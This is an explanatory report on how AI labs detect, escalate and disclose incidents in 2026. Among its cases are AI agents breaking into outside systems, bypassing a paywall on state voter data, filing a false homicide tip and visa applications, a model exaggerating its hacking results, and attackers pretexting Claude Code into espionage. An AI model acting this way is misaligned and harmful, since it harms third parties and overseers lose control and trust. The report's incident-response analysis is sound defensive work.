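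Some outside checking is under way. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. These terms are much broader than six days on OpenAI's premises, and they could let METR test Anthropic's account of when it detected each break-in, if METR chooses to.

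### The cases from October

Anthropic then widened its search to include milder misbehaviour and tests in which it had deliberately given its models internet access. It published the results on 9 October, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police and a set of forms that a model had submitted to a government website.

The false tip from an Anthropic model arrived at 11:27 pm on 18 July, The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports. In it, the model claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene of an unsolved killing. According to a police statement covered by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the department on 7 October and met its representatives the next day.

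The notification delay was therefore nine days. Anthropic also stopped the automated test and added a check to future ones. The delay did no harm, because the tip website had marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it. The police discovered this by searching the site's records after Anthropic called, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic could tell from its own logs that the model had submitted the tip, but not whether a detective was looking for the invented suspect during the delay.

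The dates of the 20 visa applications are less certain. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) also dates one application to May 2026 but the other 19 to August 2025, citing a State Department official. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but its account is more specific on this point. Anthropic told officials on 8 October 2026, more than four months after the May application. The delay for the other 19 was one to two months if they were filed in August 2026, or more than 13 months if they were filed in August 2025.

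Another case became public later that month. On 25 October, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall on Georgia voter data to collect vote totals for a statistics project. According to Anthropic's statement in The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*, Claude had not reached the registration system or individual voter records. The company had told Georgia's secretary of state and the White House about three weeks earlier. An unnamed source told Axios that federal officials had unsuccessfully urged the state office to disclose the incident.

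Anthropic's report of 9 October had already described what sounds like the same case, in which an agent exploited a flaw in a state government's website to get public data for free. The Vietnamese article *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* explains that Anthropic withheld the names of the governments and agencies to avoid exposing possible weaknesses in their sites. That is a sensible reason to withhold a name for a while, but it also let the affected agency decide when, or whether, the public would learn which state it was.

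According to the same article, Anthropic did not say how many incidents its search had found. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, thought the disclosures were inadequate and called for a deeper investigation of the causes. Without knowing the total, outsiders cannot tell whether the published cases show the company's usual speed or are the ones it handled best.

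### The delays side by side

The table gives the dates for these cases. The last column gives the intervals to detection, private notice and public disclosure, in that order. "Unclear" means the available accounts do not establish a date.

| Incident | Event | Lab detected it | First private notice | Public disclosure | Days in each interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 8 / 1 / 1 |
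| OpenAI: Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 / at least 29 / 14 |
| Anthropic: break-in found by the wider scan | January | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | July | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 / 9 / 2 |
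| Anthropic: visa applications | 1 in May 2026; 19 in August 2025 or 2026 | By 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | Unclear / unclear / 1 |
| Anthropic: Georgia voter data | Unclear | By early October | Early October | 25 October, by name | Unclear / unclear / about 21 |

In all three cases with complete dates, most of the delay in giving the first notice came before the lab had detected anything. Detection took eight of the nine days for Hugging Face, 72 of 81 for Philadelphia and up to 54 of 83 for Medicare. Three cases are a small sample. They also include only incidents that somebody eventually found, so the true average time to detection must be longer.

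The labs were often not the first to speak publicly. Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI did, and the Australian public heard about the Medicare incident from their prime minister. In Philadelphia, the police criticised Anthropic a few hours before the company published its report. A lab that plans to control the timing of the news should expect that the victim may speak first.

Hugging Face's announcement also had effects beyond its own breach. OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare case after it learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and Anthropic's search started the same month. If Hugging Face had fixed its servers and kept quiet, OpenAI might still have discovered its agents' part through the alert of 19 July, but the older cases could easily have gone unnoticed in the logs for longer.

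### Can the size of the search explain the delay?

Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI was reviewing tens of thousands of events. OpenAI said it had searched 50 petabytes of data, which is 50,000 times the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. According to Information Age, the review covered billions of training and test runs.

This is a good explanation for why a search that began after July took until August to find an event from June, but not for why a search was necessary. OpenAI had to search old records because its monitoring had not caught the agent while it was inside the portal. At that point, OpenAI would have had only a single run to review and could have sent a warning the same day.

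The size of the archive is a much weaker explanation for the 29 days after 12 August, because by then the security team had found the Medicare event and written it up. OpenAI gave ITPro a different reason for that period, saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". The best case for the company is that Medicare was one entry in a very long list, and that staff had to read the entries, discard false alarms and work out which outside systems were involved. A mistaken report to a foreign government would have embarrassed OpenAI and wasted the government's time. The agent had also visited three other Australian sites, where Marles later described its activity as entirely normal, so staff did have to separate normal activity from real incidents.

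That could justify several days, but it is hard to justify four weeks. An entry that shows an agent reading private files on a government server belongs at the top of the list, however long the list is. Contacting the victim was the fastest way to validate the facts. Services Australia had the server, so it was able to start checking on Monday 14 September and confirm the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. OpenAI had seen the value of this in July, when a call to Hugging Face about some stolen credentials settled a question within a day that neither company had answered alone.

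The delay also left the portal's flaw open to anyone else who found it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The article covers the government's decision in November to accept a review's recommendations, which include deadlines for reporting AI breaches. Burke was arguing for new laws, and an average like this is weak evidence about one old statistics portal. But even if exploiting the portal's flaw took 10 days after detection, an attacker would have had time to find and use it while OpenAI was still checking its facts.

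## How should a lab's own staff communicate during an incident?

Before a lab can warn anyone outside, whoever first notices a problem has to reach someone inside with the authority to act. That didn't happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. One team had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it in early July.

At most technology companies, an on-call responder, the engineer whose turn it is to answer alerts, first checks whether a problem is real. If it is, an incident commander takes charge and coordinates everyone else until the incident is over. The hypothetical theft from earlier, in which someone uses an employee's stolen password at night to copy an unreleased model, can illustrate what each of them has to do.

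### From the first alert to the incident commander

The responder first decides how serious the alert is, because the severity level determines whom to wake. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on control incidents, the agencies ask labs to settle their criteria and severity scores in advance, for near misses as well as incidents. They list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each lab has to write its own scale. A simple one might look like this:

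| Level | Example | Who hears at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent tries to open a blocked website and fails | The on-call responder, who records it |
| 2 | A supposedly isolated test machine turns out to have internet access | The incident commander and the owner of the test |
| 3 | An agent or intruder has got past a control, and nobody knows how far | Also the head of security and a lawyer |
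| 4 | Weights are leaving the lab, or an agent is inside someone else's system | Also the chief executive, and the board the same day |

The levels in this example depend on what has happened, whether or not anyone can explain it. In June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to a hacking test, so they knew the source of the activity but not whether it was safe to let the test continue. On this scale, the unauthorised internet access that a team noticed in May would have been at least level 2, and an incident commander would have heard about it at once.

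A responder who can't tell which level applies should pick the higher one, since the commander can lower it later. But commanders who are often woken unnecessarily will start to ignore their phones, so a lab has to keep adjusting the criteria for each level.

The incident commander makes decisions, tracks who is doing what, and leaves the technical work to others. A lab needs several people who can do this job because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, recovery now often takes weeks or months, whereas companies used to recover from most incidents within a day or two.

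The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes an example of how to divide the work, in which the "accountable" person answers for a task and the "responsible" person carries it out. The framework comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project hosted by the standards body OASIS.

| Task | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
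| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the post-mortem | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

Under this scheme, an engineer and a commander can declare an incident without asking a lawyer, which is sensible because a declaration mostly gets people's attention. The scheme has no column for executives or the board, so a lab would have to add one.

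### Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

The entry for taking a model offline is more doubtful, because the commander has to consult the lawyers first. If a lab applied the same rule to cutting a connection during a theft, the thief would keep copying while the commander consulted the lawyers.

Companies do have reasons to hesitate before shutting something down. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) draws on his work managing the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents. He describes customers who did more damage than the attacker by switching off a component without knowing what depended on it. He recommends preparing a decision tree for each component that lists the ways to contain it, the downsides of each, and who has the authority to accept them.

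Saul also recommends basing the authority to shut down a system on business impact, so a costlier shutdown would presumably need a more senior approver. This works for a company whose customer-service chatbot is misbehaving, but it is a poor rule for protecting model weights. Stopping a large training run is expensive, so the rule would send the decision to an executive when waiting does the most harm. Executives can avoid this delay by agreeing in writing beforehand to accept the cost in a few named situations, such as weights leaving the lab's network or an agent operating inside someone else's system. Whoever is on call would then stop the activity and explain afterwards.

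Some shutdowns will have to be automatic. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The October guidance recommends a policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, with automated enforcement. An automatic shutdown should also page the commander, because software could stop an agent without staff realising that they need to call a victim.

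Restarting a system is different, because a delay of a few hours rarely endangers anyone. The agencies advise labs to resume tests only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. According to the National Law Review, they also want a written record of the decision to resume and of the remaining risk. Under such a rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to brief the leaders before hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and might have mentioned the message board.

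### Executives, lawyers and the board

In the worst incidents, the commander should call the chief executive and a senior lawyer as soon as someone has stopped the immediate damage, without waiting for the investigation. Executives can commit money and reach their counterparts at other companies, and lawyers need to know early because legal deadlines may already be running. The board can hear a few hours later, but directors should see the commander's own record of events, since executives may have an interest in keeping an incident quiet.

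In the US, a company can usually keep confidential what its staff tell its lawyers to get legal advice, a protection called privilege. The October guidance doesn't mention privilege, but the National Law Review suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to preserve it. Staff may then treat every fact as confidential, including those a victim needs. But privilege generally covers the conversation with the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so a lab can keep its legal analysis private and still send the victim a timeline.

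In CoSAI's scheme, the legal team is accountable for all external communication and the press office carries it out. That suits press statements, where a careless sentence can lead to a lawsuit. But a victim's security team needs network addresses, times and an engineer who can answer questions, and it needs them sooner than the press needs a statement. A lab could assign each victim a named security engineer and give the lawyers an hour to edit the first message, without the power to block it. CoSAI recommends templates approved in advance, which would leave the lawyers much less to do during an incident.

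### The decision log and the evidence

A decision log is a running list of what staff knew, what they decided and whom they told. One person keeps it, preferably not the commander, and nobody edits old entries. The first hour and a half of the imagined theft might produce these:

| Time (UTC) | What staff know | Decision, and who made it | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | An employee's account is copying files from weight storage | Cut the connection (on-call responder) | Incident commander, by phone |
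| 02:25 | About 15% of the model has left | Declare level 4 and stop using chat (commander) | Head of security, lawyer, chief executive |
| 02:50 | The cloud provider can see where the data went | Ask the provider to keep its records (commander) | Provider's duty desk |
| 03:30 | Nobody knows yet whether the thief has the decryption keys | Call the FBI without waiting for the answer (chief executive) | FBI, chair of the board |

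The last entry would help a later reviewer most, because it records a decision that someone made without an important fact, and people often misremember how much they knew at the time. The log also shows that the lab took 80 minutes to notify the FBI, so nobody has to work out the delay from emails. A plaintiff may read the log too, but a lab without one would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably.

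The lab also has to preserve technical evidence. According to the National Law Review, the agencies' list includes the model's weights, intermediate versions of the model, network logs, the agent's written reasoning and records of actions that a control blocked. Investigators need this evidence partly because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the NIST workshop.

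One of the first instructions in any incident should therefore be to stop routine deletion of records. Saul advises companies to keep records for at least as long as they take, on average, to detect an incident. The cases from 2026 suggest that this is too short. The three with complete dates took an average of at most about 45 days to detect. A lab that deleted its records after 45 days would have had no records left of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took about eight months to find and disclose its January break-in. Longer retention can conflict with promises to delete customers' data, though this should matter less for test runs, which don't usually involve customers.

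### Why ordinary chat and email may be unsafe

An intruder with an employee's password can often read that employee's chat and email. In the imagined theft, a thief who saw the security team discussing it in their usual channel might hurry, or delete the traces and come back through another account. The thief could also pose as the employee and tell everyone that the alert is a false alarm. Chat may also stop working if the lab disconnects from the internet to contain the attack.

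An out-of-band channel therefore needs accounts that don't depend on the company's usual login system. It can be as simple as a printed list of phone numbers and a conference line run by another company. Staff should call each other back on the printed numbers, since a convincing voice no longer proves identity. They also need to copy decisions from these calls into the log and turn off automatic deletion of messages, because the channel will otherwise leave a poor record of the incident.

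Staff at AI labs use AI agents for everyday work, and an agent with access to internal chat may run on the misbehaving model. If staff suspect the model, they should keep it out of the incident channel, including any note-taking assistant. The agencies similarly recommend that people verify the key facts and that any model used to cross-check them come from a different model family. The TechRadar columnist also advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence.

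In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper, this was because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

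The first reason might explain why OpenAI didn't notify customers. The second is a weak reason not to call the FBI, which is much better placed than a software company to find out whom a hacker works for. A call would have taken little effort, and the FBI could have compared the intrusion with others it knew about. The executives may well have been right about the hacker, and no public evidence appears to contradict them, but they made that judgement without the agency that could have checked it. The public heard about the intrusion some 15 months after the staff did.

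### When the suspect is a colleague

A stolen password and a disloyal employee look much the same in the logs at first. In the imagined theft, it is therefore safer to block the account that is copying the files and save the logs before calling the employee it belongs to. If she is innocent, she can say within a minute that it isn't her, but calling first would warn her if she is the thief.

When staff suspect an insider, the incident commander should add people to the response one at a time instead of using a channel that the whole security team can read. A security investigator, a lawyer, someone from human resources and one executive may be enough at first. The group has to exclude the suspect and, for a while, the suspect's manager and close colleagues, who might mention the investigation in good faith. A small group also protects the reputation of an employee who turns out to have done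 nothing wrong.

Communication during an incident is harder if the suspect runs the systems that responders rely on. An administrator may be able to read private chat channels or change the logs, so the lab may need outside investigators and copies of the logs that its own administrators can't alter. The incident response plan should also name a second commander and a direct route to the board, in case the suspect is the first commander or an executive.

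Such a small group knows less and works more slowly, so the emergency response shouldn't wait for its inquiry. Responders can cut a connection without knowing whom the group suspects.

### Employees who disagree with their managers

Sometimes an employee thinks that managers have misjudged an alert or are keeping quiet about a breach that a victim should know about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over what it considered a leak of other information. He has called the dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to it. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw this might hesitate to write to the board.

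California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report serious dangers. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. That pace may suit a complaint about a neglected safety policy, but it is far too slow when an AI agent is already inside a hospital's network. In an emergency like that, staff need a phone number that reaches someone outside their line of management, and a rule against punishing anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith.

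### The October practices and other guidance

The agencies arranged their ten voluntary practices in five stages. The right-hand column picks out what matters most for communication.

| Stage | Practice | What it means for communication |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Write down the response to defined scenarios |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness | Set severity scores, run drills and open a channel for outsiders' reports |
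| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define what each agent may do, so that staff can recognise a breach |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Keep agents away from the monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep time-stamped records and have people verify key facts |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Settle the shutdown policy beforehand |
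| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Record the decision to resume and the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Make the reports the law requires, then voluntary ones |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Disclose details where appropriate |

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that disclosure should come as early as feasible. The National Law Review stresses that reporting happens throughout an incident, even though it is listed last. A lab that left reporting until last would warn victims only after securing its own systems.

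The channel for outsiders' reports deserves careful planning. A victim may have only a server name or the time of an intrusion, and want to know whether the agent belonged to this lab. By the time OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. A good reporting desk could have someone search the lab's records for such a clue at any hour. It would also reply when the answer is no, so that the victim can try another lab.

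The October practices build on SP 800-61r3, a general guide by Nelson and colleagues. SP 800-61r3 sorts the work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and the first three are mostly preparation. It no longer gives step-by-step instructions, on the grounds that the details change too often for a fixed document. It also advises companies to share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to end.

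CoSAI follows the same six functions but is more specific about AI. For example, it recommends that companies decide who may deploy new weights and how soon they must disclose a compromise in their supply chain. Its summary sorts incidents into performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethical problems and misuse. An agent that breaks into another company without being told to doesn't fit well into any of these categories. A lab could therefore take its roles from CoSAI, but it would need the October practices for its duties to the victims of its agents.

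On 14 May 2026, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking which incidents would justify new guidance for AI. The Hugging Face breach came two months later. NIST now plans to update 800-61, and its November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also lists work on how developers, deployers and users should divide their responsibilities.

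### What the labs have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the risks of more capable models. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for a security incident involving model weights, and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 leaves final decisions to the company's leadership, with oversight from a board committee, and directs employees with concerns to a separate policy.

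Anthropic also promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Both policies depend on what a model can do, so an agent's intrusion into a foreign health portal might not trigger either.

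Independent reviewers have given these documents low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto on significant actions such as pausing development, which is what someone responding to an incident at night most needs to know. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail. Three other companies mentioned a similar post, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored zero on that criterion.

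The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%, so most of the governance gap looks fixable. However, the scores measure written commitments, and a lab may keep a good emergency plan private for security reasons.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes an indicator on incident reporting and government notification in its AI Safety Index. The reviewers grade whole areas of a company's work, not single indicators, so companies don't get a separate grade for raising the alarm. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C.

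All these scores predate the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's 34% is for an earlier version of its policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. In its August report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised a clearer rule on who coordinates notices to affected parties, but no framework score reflects that promise yet.

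## Whom does a lab tell when outsiders misuse its models?

When outsiders misuse a model through an account, the lab can see what they are doing and cut them off, which it can't do with a stolen copy. But the people in danger are outside the lab and often don't know that anyone is attacking them, and closing the account doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside a victim's network.

A lab can't notify someone outside about every account it bans. Anthropic based one study on 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week. Some people who ask a model for help with malicious software have no victim yet, so the lab has to identify the cases where someone outside needs a warning.

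### From detection to public report

A serious case can involve seven steps:

| Step | What the lab does | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Follows up an automatic alert or a tip from outside | Each request may look harmless on its own |
| Ban | Closes the attacker's accounts | The attacker notices and may open new ones |
| Evidence | Saves requests, answers and network addresses | Routine deletion and promises of privacy |
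| Warning | Tells the targets what the attacker has reached | The lab may not know whether an attack worked |
| Referral | Calls the police or a cyber agency | Deciding how much certainty to wait for |
| Indicators | Gives other defenders traces to search for | The attacker may see them too |
| Public report | Explains what happened | Being useful without teaching the attack |

The order is only a rough guide. For example, the lab should save the evidence before it closes an account, in case closing it triggers deletion. Once an attacker is inside someone's network, it is usually better to ban the account and look for victims in the saved records. Leaving the account open for a while could reveal more victims through new requests, but the attacker would keep using the lab's model to do damage.

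The first alert may also come from outside the lab. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that produced Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found the account after a tip from the group behind All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence. A lab's desk for outside reports should therefore accept warnings about its users as well as its agents.

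### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. In 2025 the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers, government agencies and other organisations in several countries. The attackers told the model they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

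The response went as follows:

- **Mid-September 2025.** Anthropic detected the activity and began an investigation.
- **The next ten days.** It banned accounts as it found them, notified "affected entities as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.
- **13 November.** It published its report.
- **26 November.** The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking the company to testify.
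- **17 December.** Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House hearing that nobody had broken into Anthropic itself. He said the company had shared information about the threat with the US government.

Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown. If it warned every identified victim within those ten days, it was much faster than OpenAI, which took a month or more to contact Services Australia in 2026. But Anthropic did not date any of its notices, and "as appropriate" could mean that it told all 30 targets or only those with a confirmed break-in. It disclosed the campaign publicly about seven weeks after the ten days ended.

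All 30 organisations could use a warning. Those that had kept the attackers out would still want to know that a foreign state was interested in them. For those that had been breached, the warning mattered more than the ban, because Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to their systems to other teams for longer operations, which those teams could carry on without Claude.

Claude also sometimes exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. So Anthropic couldn't treat the model's own record as proof of a break-in, and had good reason to check before alarming anyone. But as in the Medicare case, the quickest check may be to ask the system's owner, who can test a password in minutes.

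### Did Anthropic share enough?

Security researchers complained that they could do very little with the November report. It had no indicators of compromise, the traces that defenders look for in their own records, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained no actionable intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack quotes another specialist who lists what such a report usually contains, including web domains, file fingerprints and the attackers' tools. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that, as a result, other organisations couldn't check whether they had been victims too.

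Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said. This answers the charge that Anthropic kept everything to itself, but a chemical company without such an agreement still had no indicators to search for. Holding indicators back can make sense, because attackers who read them can switch to new servers. But that reason was fairly weak by November, because the group had already learned from the bans in September that Anthropic had found it.

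Critics also questioned Anthropic's motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic later used the case to argue for export controls. Graham told Congress that the company could detect the attackers only because they had to use American systems, and that the US should therefore keep restricting chip exports to China. A lab with a political interest in a report can still get the facts right, but that interest makes it more important to publish details that outsiders can check.

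Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators such as attackers' network addresses and the places where they sent stolen data. These indicators may not stay useful for long. The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents watched for security products that detected its malicious software, then rebuilt the software until nothing detected it. Indicators published months later can still help a victim search old logs, but defenders need them within days or even hours to block an attack in progress.

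### Criminals who attack through their victims' accounts

The September report also covers break-ins by people Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. If an attack takes three hours, even a very fast warning will mostly help the victim limit the damage.

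In the second case, the lab should call the provider first, because the provider knows who its customers are and can close the hole. But the provider may be slow to admit the breach, and the lab may be able to read some of the customers' names in the attacker's requests. It would be sensible for the lab to give the provider a short deadline, then contact the customers it can identify.

These attackers also stole the keys that victims used to pay for AI models, and ran further attacks with them. They used one stolen key for about three weeks. In the lab's records, such an attack appears to come from the legitimate customer. If the lab only bans the account, it cuts off the victim, who may not realise that the attackers are still in its other systems, so the lab has to phone the account holder as well as the targets.

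Anthropic writes that it banned the accounts and engaged authorities, industry partners and victims. Again it gives no dates, so nobody outside the company can work out how soon it notified each group. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have waited around nine months to hear about the earliest cases.

### When should a lab call the police?

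A company under attack can check its own computers, but when a user writes about hurting people, there may be no named target to warn. The lab has to decide whether to call the police.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five children and a teacher at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without alerting the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system flagged the account and that human reviewers then saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI contacted it after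 the attack.

There is less evidence about the internal argument. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* repeats the Journal's report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm, so it is not a neutral source. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) also relays that staff discussed a referral.

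In the control incidents of 2026, most of the known delay came before the lab noticed anything. In this case, OpenAI noticed the misuse about eight months before the attack but failed to alert the police. Nobody knows whether a call in June would have prevented the killings. The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account and reported it to the police.

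The Republic reports that OpenAI's threshold at the time was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The argument for a high threshold is that a service with many users would otherwise report many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 500 million users and flags one in 100,000 of them each year for violent talk. Suppose also that five of those flagged are really planning an attack. Reporting everyone flagged would give the police 5,000 names, with 999 innocent people for each dangerous one. Some innocent people would get a frightening visit over a short story or a bad joke, and others might stop confiding in a chatbot that had been urging them to get help.

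But human reviewers can discard most of the 5,000, and the "imminent" test they applied in June was a poor one. It suits an emergency call, when the question is whether to send a police car tonight, but works badly for someone who may act in eight months. Reviewers also see only the conversation, while police may know about earlier calls to the address or guns in the house. A lab could therefore make an emergency call when violence seems close, and a slower referral to police who specialise in assessing threats when the danger seems real but its timing is unknown.

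O'Leary writes that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI refers an account. She says OpenAI would refer the June account under the new rules. The company also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic reviews of its automatic thresholds.

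The new threshold is still unclear. The revised criteria refer to a potential risk of "imminent violence", which doesn't obviously describe an account eight months before an attack, so reviewers must be reading "imminent" loosely. The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI began loosening them before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts OpenAI had banned under the old rule. Such a review might have caught this account, and labs should probably always do one when they lower their threshold.

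OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. OpenAI's promise of direct contacts applied to Canada. Less than seven months after making it, the company reported the Medicare breach to an Australian agency's public mailbox.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier

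In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a limited number of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered dangerous because of its hacking ability. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using details from an earlier leak at another company.

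The evidence for the access is good. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It is unclear what the investigation eventually found.

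Anthropic and its supplier could still end the unauthorised use because the weights had not been stolen. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published, and Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests that it may have learned of the problem from journalists. The source apparently told a reporter and asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. A lab would hear sooner if contractors' staff could use its internal reporting channel with the same protection as employees.

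The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic's September report gives this some support because the company found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models, but that is weak evidence if Anthropic had also failed to notice the forum group. The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal hacker who tried a similar route, attacking about 30 AI companies in four days in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model through one of them. Every attempt to reach the model failed. A supplier with access to a restricted model therefore needs to know whom to call at the lab, and the lab needs the supplier's logs to find out who got in.

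### Plans for restricting or withdrawing a model

Banning an account is enough when one group is responsible, but if thousands of people can misuse a newly discovered ability, the lab may have to restrict the model for everyone. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out an early plan for this in *Deployment corrections* (2023). They found very little public work on the subject at the time.

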